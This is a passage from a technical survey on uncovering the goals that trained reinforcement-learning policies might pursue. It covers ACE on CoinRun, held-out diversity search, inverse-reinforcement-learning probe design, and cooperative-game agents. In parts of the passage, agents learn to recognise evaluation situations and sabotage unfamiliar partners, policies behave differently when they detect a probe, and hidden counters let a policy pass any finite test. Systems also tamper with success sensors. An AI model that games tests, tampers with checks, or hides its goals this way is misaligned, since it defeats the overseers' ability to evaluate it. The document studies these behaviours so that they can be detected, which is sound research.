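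Ordinary training lasted 200 million steps. In the 50 unrewarded levels with randomly placed coins, the agent moved mainly right and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each level. At each step, ACE received the last two images, with a bar along the top whose shade of gray encoded the agent's action. After a person chose the coin reward from the two candidates, the agent trained on its own estimate of that reward for another 100,000 steps. The cautious version involved no human choice, and the agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards.

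| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The change in goal also shows in individual levels. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent got stuck to the left of some monsters, but the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them.

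It is harder to judge how complete the change was. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper does not separate levels in which the agent died from those in which it went past the coin. It also does not include an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins, which would show how often an agent could reach the coin. The paper reports a single rate for each agent and does not indicate how much that rate would vary between training runs.

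ACE's intermediate step matters more for listing goals than its final rate does. ACE turned one training task into two explicit reward functions, and a developer could train a separate policy on each. Armstrong and colleagues expect agents eventually to choose between the candidates themselves, but listing possible goals doesn't require that choice.

The 2023 paper describes ACE as proprietary and does not explain how it finds the candidates, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment from the paper alone. No independent replication appears to have followed.

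### A published version of ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later published a loss function for ACE, which they describe as patent pending, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The loss function addresses a problem that the CoinRun data would pose for DivDis and D-BAT. The data covers 50 levels with 50 steps each, so it contains at most 2,500 moments. Each candidate reward is given at most once per level, so the two can differ at no more than 100 of those moments. The spurious ratio is therefore at least 0.96, close to the point where both older methods do no better than chance.

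Daniels and colleagues measure disagreement by the mix rate, which for two hypotheses is one minus the spurious ratio. The user sets a lower bound on it, such as 0.1. With 1,000 unlabeled images and two heads, the algorithm then picks 100 images on which the heads should disagree. By default, it takes the 50 where head 1 is most likely to predict no and head 2 yes, and the 50 where the reverse is most likely. It trains the heads to make those predictions more confidently and repeats the selection as the heads change. The heads can agree on the other 900 images without penalty.

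This lets small initial differences between the heads grow into separate hypotheses. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of hypotheses minimizes this loss whenever the user's lower bounds are no higher than the true rates of disagreement. The correct pair minimizes D-BAT's loss only at a mix rate of exactly 1, and DivDis's loss only at a single mix rate that depends on the balance of classes and is usually about 0.5. Daniels and colleagues also compared the methods on six image and text tasks with mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, while ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly at lower ones.

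ACE was also better at recovering both hypotheses. On the original Waterbirds photos, where a few birds in training are on the "wrong" background, DivDis and ACE with a bound of 0.5 identified the bird about equally well (91.0% and 92.8%). But the head that should have learned the background classified it correctly 90.7% of the time with ACE and 72.9% with DivDis. This difference matters a great deal when building a list of goals, because a proxy goal that is learned inaccurately will give poor predictions of what a proxy-seeker does. It hardly matters to a developer who only wants the bird classifier.

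A further test measured whether a classifier could tell real successes from cases in which an AI system had tampered with the sensors that report success. ACE beat DivDis on both datasets tested. It did not beat the best specialized method on either, but came within one percentage point of it on one.

The published method still depends heavily on the lower bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on fresh data gets noticeably worse, but they used the true mix rates to decide what counted as noticeable. They also warn that heads may learn to disagree about irrelevant features. All the experiments use classifiers, so nobody has yet shown publicly that this loss would recover the coin and the right end of the level from CoinRun images.

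### An archive with held-out descriptors

A quality-diversity search could use held-out levels without explicit reward functions. It would score each new policy in the training environment and discard any that scored too low. It would then run each remaining policy on held-out levels and compute its behavior descriptor from those runs alone. The rest of MAP-Elites could stay as it is.

In the 2-by-5 grid, suppose the held-out level starts the agent at L3 with the coin at L1, and the descriptor records which end of the row the agent reaches first. The archive then has two cells instead of five, one for coin-seekers and one for corner-seekers. The five routes that filled the original archive no longer get separate cells, because the descriptor records an outcome rather than a path.

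This archive would keep a rare coin-seeker, whereas the original one might discard it in a tie. But the descriptor only sorts the policies that the search produces. If 10% of those policies are coin-seekers, 50 candidates will almost certainly include one. If only one in 500 has a particular goal, the search needs as many candidates to find it as repeated training needs runs.

In CoinRun, the coin-seekers may be rarer still. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained standard CoinRun agents and found signs that the agents' internal state does not represent the coin at all. Adding a little noise to such a policy's parameters is unlikely to make it seek coins. A search would probably have to reward disagreement on the held-out levels directly, so that policies learn to represent the coin.

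Existing methods would need only small changes to measure diversity on held-out environments. SMERL could apply its classifier to states from held-out runs while still requiring near-optimal return in training. DvD could build its action vectors from held-out states. Either change would give two policies a bonus for behaving differently where their goals differ, even if they behave identically in training.

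The results for classifiers suggest that the form of this bonus would matter. Suppose the first policy is a corner-seeker, and the held-out situations put the agent at L3 with the coin at L1, L2 or L4. The corner-seeker goes right in all three. A coin-seeker would go left, left and right, agreeing with the corner-seeker only in the last. A bonus for maximum disagreement would be highest for a policy that goes left every time, even when the coin is at L4. Mutual information would not favor the coin-seeker either, because it is zero for any second policy when the first always makes the same move. ACE's selective loss could accept the coin-seeker, but only if someone set its lower bounds to suit the one kind of disagreement that occurs here.

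Adding held-out levels gives a finer description but also many more cells. Twenty levels with two outcomes each give about a million cells, most of which would not correspond to any simple goal. For example, a policy that goes to the coin on levels 1, 4 and 17 and to the corner on the others would get its own cell. Using a few summary numbers instead, such as how often a policy reaches one object before another, would avoid this problem.

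The preference scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents are a working example of such a summary. An archive could use a few of those scores as its dimensions, such as the average preference for red over black and for crosses over rings. Its cells would then correspond to ranges of goals rather than routes through a maze.

The closest existing search seems to be *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026), a method for classifiers. It adds small layers to one trained network to rescale its internal signals, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust those layers and find variants that are about as accurate as the original but make different predictions. This requires no retraining, which would be a great advantage for policies that take a lot of compute to train. However, if a policy never learned to represent the coin, rescaling its signals may not be enough to produce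 a coin-seeker.

### What the held-out levels must contain

All of these methods need someone to supply situations in which the hypotheses predict different behavior. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, list two drawbacks of training models to disagree, which are its dependence on such data and the computation it requires. Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't remove the dependence. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies learners that receive labeled data from several environments, which is more than a diversity search gets from held-out levels. Even with unlimited data, these learners may be unable to identify the right feature if the environments do not differ in how the misleading feature relates to the label. A few environments that differ in this way can be more useful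 than many similar ones.

Moving the coin in CoinRun separates policies that seek the coin from policies that move right, but it doesn't distinguish some other goals. If every level ends in a wall on the right, a policy that seeks the wall and one that just moves right will act alike wherever the coin is. Langosco and colleagues had to make the wall permeable to test the difference, which they could do only because they had already thought of walls as a possible goal. An algorithm might do some of this work by choosing the levels, as in the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but it can choose only from the kinds of level it can generate.

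The policies also have to stay competent on the held-out levels, or the archive may fill up with policies that fail in different ways. One policy might freeze when the coin is in a new place, another might run into the nearest obstacle and a third might walk in circles, and each would get its own cell. A search could require basic skills that serve any plausible goal, such as surviving in CoinRun or reaching some object quickly in a maze. This works only if whoever sets the requirement can recognize competent behavior without knowing the policy's goal. For example, a policy that stands still might be incompetent, or it might be skillfully avoiding obstacles to stay alive.

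Even competent policies can disagree only because training rewarded them for disagreeing. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails if it is easier to tell the unlabeled data from the training data than to learn a second useful feature. The second model can then agree with the first on training images and contradict it on unlabeled ones. A policy could similarly go to the corner when the coin is there and head in the opposite direction when the coin is anywhere else. It would get a full score in training and its own cell in the archive, but training without the disagreement bonus might never produce it.

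## Choosing environments that reveal the goal

A held-out level separates two goals only if it happens to put them in conflict. A more systematic approach is to work out which reward functions could explain a policy's behavior so far, then build the environment that would rule out the most of them. Such an environment is a counterfactual probe, a situation built to show what a policy would do if one chosen feature of the world were different. The theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior.

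### Rewards that fit one environment

Let P_a(s, s′) be the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and let P_π be the same matrix for the actions that the policy π chooses. R lists one reward per state. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved that π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every component, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the discounted reward that π will collect from each state onward. The factor P_π − P_a compares the next states that π leads to with those that a leads to. The condition therefore holds if the agent could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to π.

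Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the set of all reward functions that meet this condition in an environment E:

K(E, π) = {R : (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for all a, and R_min ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max for all s}

For example, suppose there are two rooms, X and Y, and the agent can stay in its room or switch. If it always stays in X and always leaves Y, the condition reduces to R(X) ≥ R(Y). With rewards between 0 and 1, this rules out half of the possible pairs. The other half includes pairs in which Y is worthless and pairs in which Y is almost as good as X.

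If the agent has the same reward function in several environments, that function must belong to K for each of them, so each new environment can only shrink the set of candidates. Earlier work mostly looked for good rules for picking one member of K, while Amin and Singh look for environments that make K smaller.

In the 2-by-5 grid, K still contains both "get the coin" and "reach the corner" after training. If the agent then goes left from L3 when the coin is at L1, that move eliminates "reach the corner" from K.

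### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Some ambiguity remains no matter which environments are chosen. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every reward, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states lead to identical behavior. A constant reward function also fits any behavior, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer one action to another. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability.

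Amin and Singh rescale each non-constant reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. They prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions match. For rewards that depend only on the state, this result gives a rule for deciding when two goals on a list count as different.

Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains because the agent has not yet faced an environment that would resolve it. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and some of these paths pass through a square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little. Changing the walls reveals that y is rewarding too. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8, arriving seven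 steps sooner would make up for a reward as low as 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% of the reward at x, so this choice also roughly indicates how rewarding y is.

### Finding four rewards by binary search

Suppose an experimenter can build any environment on a fixed set of states and can see which action the agent would take in each state. Amin and Singh's algorithm then finds the rewards in two stages. For example, four states A, B, C and D might have hidden rewards of 3, 13, 10 and 5, which rescale to 0, 1, 0.7 and 0.2.

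The first stage finds the best and worst states. In experiment 1, the agent can stay where it is or switch between A and B, and likewise between C and D. It chooses B over A and C over D, so the best state must be B or C and the worst must be A or D. Experiment 2 pairs B with C and A with D. The agent chooses B and D, so B is the best state and A is the worst.

The second stage compares the other states with gambles between these two. The agent can never leave A or B. In C and D, it can either stay forever or gamble, with some chance of ending up in B and otherwise ending up in A. A 50% chance of B is worth 0.5, so an agent in C will refuse it and an agent in D will accept. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards:

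| Experiment | Chance of B offered in C | Choice in C | Range for C | Chance of B offered in D | Choice in D | Range for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | Gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.625 | Stay | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.125 | Stay | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.6875 | Stay | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.1875 | Stay | 0.1875 to 0.25 |

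The midpoints, about 0.72 and 0.22, are each within 0.02 of the true values. The experimenter cannot recover the original values of 3, 13, 10 and 5, because their scale has no effect on behavior.

For d states and a maximum allowed error of ε, the first stage takes about log d experiments, because each one halves the number of candidates. The second takes about log(1/ε), because each experiment halves the range for every state at once. The total grows at most in proportion to log(d/ε). For a million states and an error of 0.001, about 29 environments are enough.

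This count understates how much data is needed, because each experiment reveals the agent's choice in all million states. Someone who can only watch runs would see very few of those choices per run, since an agent that stays in C never shows what it would do in D. They would still need only a few environments, but the number of runs would grow with the number of states.

### When only some environments are available

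Few experimenters can send an agent from any state to any other with a chosen probability, so Amin and Singh consider an experimenter with a limited set of environments. They measure progress by the volume of reward functions that the experiments have ruled out, f = V − Vol(K), where V is the initial volume and K is the set of reward functions that remain. At each step, their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest increase in f, whichever reward function in K is the true one.

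An environment never rules out more reward functions later in the sequence than it would have earlier, because previous environments may already have ruled some of them out. Amin and Singh use this to prove that greedy choice is nearly optimal. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain value of f with n experiments, the greedy algorithm gets within ε of that value in at most n ln(V/ε) experiments. For n = 5 and V/ε = 1,000, this is about 35 experiments.

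Tests of the algorithm used 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The error was the largest mistake on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The greedy algorithm reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

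Finding the large reward but missing a small one would give an error near 1. Random mazes therefore revealed the agent's main goal but not its minor ones. The greedy algorithm did better, even though it chose each maze from only ten random ones and estimated the volume from 1,000 sampled reward functions.

Volume is a questionable measure for listing goals, because most reward functions on 100 squares are arbitrary lists of numbers that no training process is likely to instill. Amin and Singh's method also accepts a prior, which weights some reward functions more than others. A prior concentrated on simple goals would direct the experiments toward telling those goals apart, but someone has to supply it.

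### When two environments suffice

A policy's exact action probabilities can reveal more than its preferred actions do. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each observed agent, or expert, maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by λ. Such an expert takes better actions more often, so its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

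One environment is still not enough. For any list of state values v, the reward function

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

makes the observed policy optimal, where T gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over next states s′. Since v can be anything, one unknown number per state remains.

An expert with the same reward r in a second environment gives a second formula for r. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the discount factor alone was enough to determine the reward up to a constant,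 as was changing only how often the agent slips to a random neighboring square (from 20% to 40% of the time).

This method cannot identify the reward, however many experts it uses, if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes depending only on its own previous value. An agent that values a north wind for its own sake would act the same as one that doesn't, because nothing either agent does affects the wind.

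Such hidden preferences do no harm as long as the agent cannot change the feature. Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward in a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent. But after observing four experts under different wind patterns, they could train an optimal agent for any other wind pattern. The coin in CoinRun is like the wind because the agent cannot move it. An agent might prefer levels with the coin on the left, but its behavior would reveal this preference only in a level where it could push the coin.

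Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investments, random productivity shocks made the reward unidentifiable. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), they could identify the weights exactly using two environments. With this assumption, however, the method cannot find a goal that depends on anything else.

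### Probes that a trained network can notice

These theorems assume that the agent understands each new environment and acts optimally in it, but a frozen network may do neither. If state C looked the same in every experiment above, a frozen network would make the same choice there regardless of the probability of reaching B. Retraining the network in each environment would teach it the new rules, but it would require a reward in each one and could change the goal under study. A probe for a trained network therefore has to change something the network can observe, such as the position of a coin.

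De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, show one way to find such probes. In their example, a network learns to drive by copying an expert's actions, using images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the expert brakes. The network can copy the expert almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians. They also cite results from a driving simulator, where networks that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than networks that did not, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4).

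De Haan and colleagues consider every set of input features that the expert might be using. They write a set as a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, and train a single network on randomly chosen masks:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of features, and X ⊙ G sets the masked ones to zero. The network thus contains 2ⁿ policies. They run a mixture of these policies to collect states, then score each state by how much the policies disagree:

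D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and π_mix is the average policy. The score is 0 if all the policies agree in a state, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if half always brake there and half never do. An expert labels the states with the highest scores, and the labels show which features matter. Another version needs no expert and compares how much reward the masked policies earn.

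On two simple control tasks, both versions identified the right features, and the reward version needed only tens of episodes. DAgger, an older method that asks the expert about the states the learner visits, needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to earn similar rewards. On three Atari games, only the reward version worked. The method in *Causal Confusion* also depends on having separate features. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of one task by rotating them, the reward with expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

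The collection of masked policies is more useful for listing goals than the final choice is. A researcher could keep every mask whose policy does well in training, then look for states where those policies disagree. However, a mask controls only what a policy can see. Masking the coin in CoinRun prevents a policy from seeking it, but leaving the coin visible doesn't ensure that the policy seeks it, since the policy may still go right regardless.

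Querying an expert is not always possible. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids the need for queries by varying the starting state and masking the features that cause confusion. The method worked on two simple control tasks, but it may also mask some harmless features.

### Building situations to cause disagreement

States that policies happen to visit may not include the most revealing ones. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, construct inputs on which two image classifiers disagree. To make classifier A see a 7 and classifier B a 3, they maximize

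c(x) = min{p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x)}

where p_A(7|x) is the probability that A gives to the image x containing a 7. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.30 to 7, the score is 0.70, just below their cutoff of 0.75. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the score.

They applied this to nine classifiers of handwritten digits, then showed 30 people 720 of the resulting images, on which classifiers disagreed, and 100 ordinary test images. On the test images alone, classifiers trained only to tell digits apart predicted people's judgments better than two classifiers that model what each digit looks like. When the images that caused disagreement were included, those two predicted people's judgments best.

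Some disagreements revealed nothing about what a classifier had learned. When both classifiers had been trained only to tell digits apart, most of the images looked meaningless to people. Similarly, two policies could press different buttons when shown noise, which would reveal nothing about their goals. A search for revealing levels should therefore change features such as the positions of coins and walls rather than pixels, and compare where complete runs end rather than single actions.

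The same score could then work for policies. If A reaches the coin first in 95% of runs on some level and B reaches the end wall first in 80%, the level separates them well. If the search finds no such level, the policies may still differ on a level it missed. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 36 for nine policies to 4,950 for 100. Golan and colleagues suggest testing only a sample of pairs.

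Recent work on generating environments mostly studies one policy at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the adversary in their regret-based training could use a second policy to estimate the best possible return. The adversary would then favor levels where the two policies earn different returns, which is close to searching for disagreement. But the adversary could miss levels where both policies earn the same return by pursuing different goals. Comparing what the policies reach would catch these cases without requiring a correct reward on the new levels.

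*EnvHarness* (2026) describes a system that modifies an existing environment to expose a given policy's weaknesses. It chooses the modifications based on the policy's observed behavior, without looking inside the network. A similar system could modify environments to expose differences between two policies. Producing the environments need not be expensive. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports generating varied environments for language models at about $4.12 each. At that price, 25 environments, the number used in the maze experiment, would cost about $103.

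### Mistakes, missing features and changing goals

Inverse reinforcement learning treats every choice as evidence of what the agent wants, so a mistake can look like a preference. If the agent in state C wrongly gambles in experiment 3 but chooses correctly from then on, the range becomes 0 to 0.5, and the final estimate is 0.47 instead of 0.72. Repeating each experiment would correct occasional slips, but not mistakes the agent makes every time.

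Such failures are likely in unfamiliar environments. The yellow-line maze agents, for example, navigated poorly when the line was blue. In AutoEnv, inverting how environments were presented, without changing their rules, made the tasks harder for language models. Probes that differ more from training may in principle separate goals better, but the resulting behavior may also be less indicative of any goal.

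The experimenter also has to describe the states in terms that can express the goal. Suppose the description of the grid includes the agent's position but not the coin's. A coin-seeker that goes left in one level and right in another then seems to prefer a different end of the row in each. The only rewards that fit both levels make the two ends equally good, so the analysis would miss the agent's goal.

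Combining experiments is valid only if the agent has the same reward function in all of them. If an agent prefers cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, a single reward function can fit its choices only by giving all three the same value. When only constant reward functions remain, the experimenter learns that something is wrong, but not whether the agent made mistakes, the description left something out, or the agent's goal depends on the situation. A policy that behaves differently when it recognizes a probe would cause the same problem.

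### Why finite tests need a limit on complexity

A competent policy could pass any fixed series of tests and still pursue something else later. Edward Moore proved a general result of this kind in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. For any machine with finitely many hidden internal states, and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given exactly the same outputs.

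A policy could count its moves, seeking the coin for the first 10,000 and the corner after that. No experiment of 10,000 moves or fewer could distinguish it from a policy that always seeks the coin.

The counter needs about 10,000 internal states, so a limit well below that would rule this policy out. If two machines have at most n states each and differ at all, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. But an experimenter who cannot see inside the machines may have to try many sequences. With four possible inputs and ten states per machine, there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, sequences of the maximum length. A network whose memory consists of 1,000 on-off units could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so the limit set by its size is too high to be useful in practice.

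Moore's result concerns the worst case. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Automata, experiments with" notes that experiments can still decipher a large share of such machines. A researcher might reasonably assume that training rarely produces policies with hidden counters, but the tests themselves cannot confirm this.

### If the agent may be irrational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π and accounts for the agent's biases and mistakes. Behavior reveals only the policy, p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

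A policy that always goes to the corner, regardless of where the coin is, could have a competent planner and a reward for reaching the corner. It could also have a reward for getting the coin and a fixed belief that the coin is in the corner. Or it could have a reward for avoiding the corner and a planner that always chooses the worst action for that reward. Testing the policy in more environments would not show which explanation is right, because each is consistent with what the policy does in all of them.

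Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Any complete explanation has to determine the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a planner can be about as simple as the policy if it ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little complexity. The argument depends on how one measures simplicity, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable programming language.

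They conclude that inferring a goal requires an assumption that can't come from observation. One such assumption is that a policy's goal is whatever it competently brings about, which would make reaching the corner the goal of the policy above. This definition is reasonable for predicting what the policy will do without further training, but it may not predict the effect of more training. If training corrected a false belief about where coins are, a policy whose goal had always been the coin would start collecting it, while one whose goal was the corner would only get there faster.

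## When policies learn to recognize the test

Rewarding policies for acting differently on held-out levels may only teach them to recognize those levels. Pagliardini and colleagues' warning about image classifiers suggests this risk. Researchers have seen the problem several times in cooperative games, where some methods reward agents for playing badly with unfamiliar partners.

### Conventions and cross-play

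In the video game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and score by cooking, plating and delivering onion soup. They can divide the work in several ways. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, call each division a convention, an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. A convention π includes a policy for each player. Its self-play score J(π, π) is the average return when both players follow it. The cross-play score J(π_A, π_B) is the average return when one player follows convention A and the other follows B. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) calls two conventions compatible if their cross-play score is at least as high as their self-play scores.

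Differences in style don't lower a cross-play score. If two teams divide the work the same way but take different routes around the kitchen, they can swap players without losing points. A low cross-play score therefore seems to avoid the problem of the 2-by-5 grid, where diversity measures counted routes.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players each move left or right k times without seeing each other's moves. A team earns one prize if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, and another prize for one specific sequence out of the 2²ᵏ possible. With k = 3, players moving at random win the first prize in a quarter of games and the second in one game out of 64, on average. Two agents trained with Derek and Isola's diversity term almost always both went for the first prize, differing only in moves that had no effect. When Sarkar and colleagues penalized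 cross-play instead, the second agent consistently found the rare prize.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, built a population method, LIPO, on this idea. Each convention π_A in the population maximizes

J(π_A, π_A) − λ · max_B J(π_A, π_B)

where λ is a weight and the maximum picks out the most compatible of the other conventions. LIPO found more solutions than its rivals in two simple games.

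A set of policies can score high on diversity and still miss conventions, even when none of the policies recognize the test. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example with four corners, where a complete set has one convention per corner. With weight α on cross-play, LIPO's objective is 36 − 48α for the complete set and 40 − 40α for a set that covers two corners twice, so the incomplete set scores higher for every positive α.

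### Handshakes and sabotage

Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act adversarially toward partners that behave differently. An agent can get a low cross-play score by detecting that its partner is unfamiliar and then sabotaging the game.

Sarkar and colleagues describe a signal, which they call a handshake, that lets a policy in Overcooked check whether it is playing with its usual partner. One player starts by putting a plate in an odd place. Its usual partner picks the plate up, but an unfamiliar one keeps fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first player stops cooperating. The handshake barely lowers the score in self-play, and it can make two otherwise identical conventions look incompatible.

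Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured sabotage in a cooperative card game. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give limited hints to help each other play cards in order, for up to 25 points. Players lose one of three lives for each wrong card, and losing all three ends the game with a score of zero. Cui and colleagues trained agents with a simplified version of LIPO. The agents mostly played with copies of themselves, but in about a quarter of games they played with a fixed partner, with the sign of their rewards flipped.

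These agents averaged almost 24 points with themselves and almost none with the fixed partner. Cui and colleagues counted how often the agents played a card that earlier hints had shown to be unplayable. This happened 1.1 to 2.4 times per game with the fixed partner and about 1.6 times with partners the agents had never trained against, compared with about 0.06 times for an ordinary agent playing with itself. The agents had apparently learned to notice when a partner didn't follow their convention.

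### Hiding the partner's identity

Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, prevents an agent from using the history of the game to identify its partner. At every training step, it draws a new partner, either the fixed partner (with the reward reversed) or the agent itself, and then redraws the hidden cards. If it has drawn the fixed partner, the new cards are ones that would be likely if that partner had made all the earlier moves. The agent sees the same history in either case, so it cannot wait for evidence of an unfamiliar partner before deciding whether to cooperate.

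With ADVERSITY, sabotage fell to at most 0.1 times per game. The table shows the average scores of two agents trained to differ from Rank Bot, a player that favors hints about card ranks:

| Partner | Simplified LIPO agent | ADVERSITY agent |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 23.70 | 24.33 |
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.21 |
| Color Bot, which favors hints about color | 1.09 | 19.84 |
| Clone Bot, which imitates human players | 0.80 | 9.95 |
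| OBL, which avoids arbitrary signals | 0.52 | 20.57 |

Both agents do badly with Rank Bot, and that score alone would make the LIPO agent look slightly more diverse. But the ADVERSITY agent uses color hints to point out playable cards and plays well with Color Bot, while the LIPO agent fails with every partner. The LIPO agents also differed from their fixed partners in how they gave and answered hints, so sabotage and a new convention can occur together.

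ADVERSITY needs hidden information that it can redraw, so it doesn't work in games where players see everything. Sarkar and colleagues' method for such games, CoMeDi, trains conventions one at a time. Each new convention π maximizes

J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*) + β · J_M(π, π*)

where π* is the most compatible earlier convention and J_M is the score in "mixed-play". A mixed-play game starts with moves drawn at random from both conventions. At a random moment it switches to self-play without warning, and only the rewards after the switch count. A failed handshake may therefore come just before a stretch of ordinary cooperation, and an agent that responds with sabotage loses points.

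The experiment tested different values of β in a game where two players stand on a line of five spots and must each move one or two spots per turn. The players gain a point whenever they land on the same spot, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The game lasts two turns, so a perfect score is 2.

| β | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
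|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Anyone who chose β by the lowest cross-play score would choose 0, the only setting with clear sabotage. At β = 1, the new agent follows the first convention in about a quarter of games. The best value, 0.5, is easy to identify here because stepping off the line is an obvious mistake. In a game where mistakes are less obvious, a researcher might not know which behavior to look for.

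### Rational policy gradient

Hiding the partner's identity cannot prevent all sabotage, because some sabotage doesn't depend on recognizing anyone. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a game in which two players each make one choice and receive the same payoff:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
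| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two sensible conventions are (A, C) and (B, E). Both score 1 in self-play, and a mixed team scores 0. Suppose the diversity objective adds the self-play scores and subtracts a quarter of each cross-play score, the weight that Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments. The sensible pair gets 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Replacing C with D in the first convention raises the total to 0.9 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.15, so the objective favors D even though D is worse than C against either choice by the other player. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so ADVERSITY and CoMeDi have no signal to hide.

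Lauffer and colleagues instead require each policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D, because C is always better. It also rules out a cook who blocks the plates, assuming no partner would make blocking them the best way to score.

Their algorithm, rational policy gradient, enforces this indirectly. Each agent trains to maximize the ordinary task reward with a special partner, called its manipulator. The manipulators are responsible for diversity, but they can affect it only through what the agents learn from playing with them. In each round, the algorithm

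1. copies the agents and trains the copies briefly with their manipulators;
2. pairs the copies with one another and measures the diversity objective;
3. adjusts the manipulators in the direction that would have improved this objective, by differentiating through the training in step 1;
4. updates the real agents with their manipulators, still using only the task reward.

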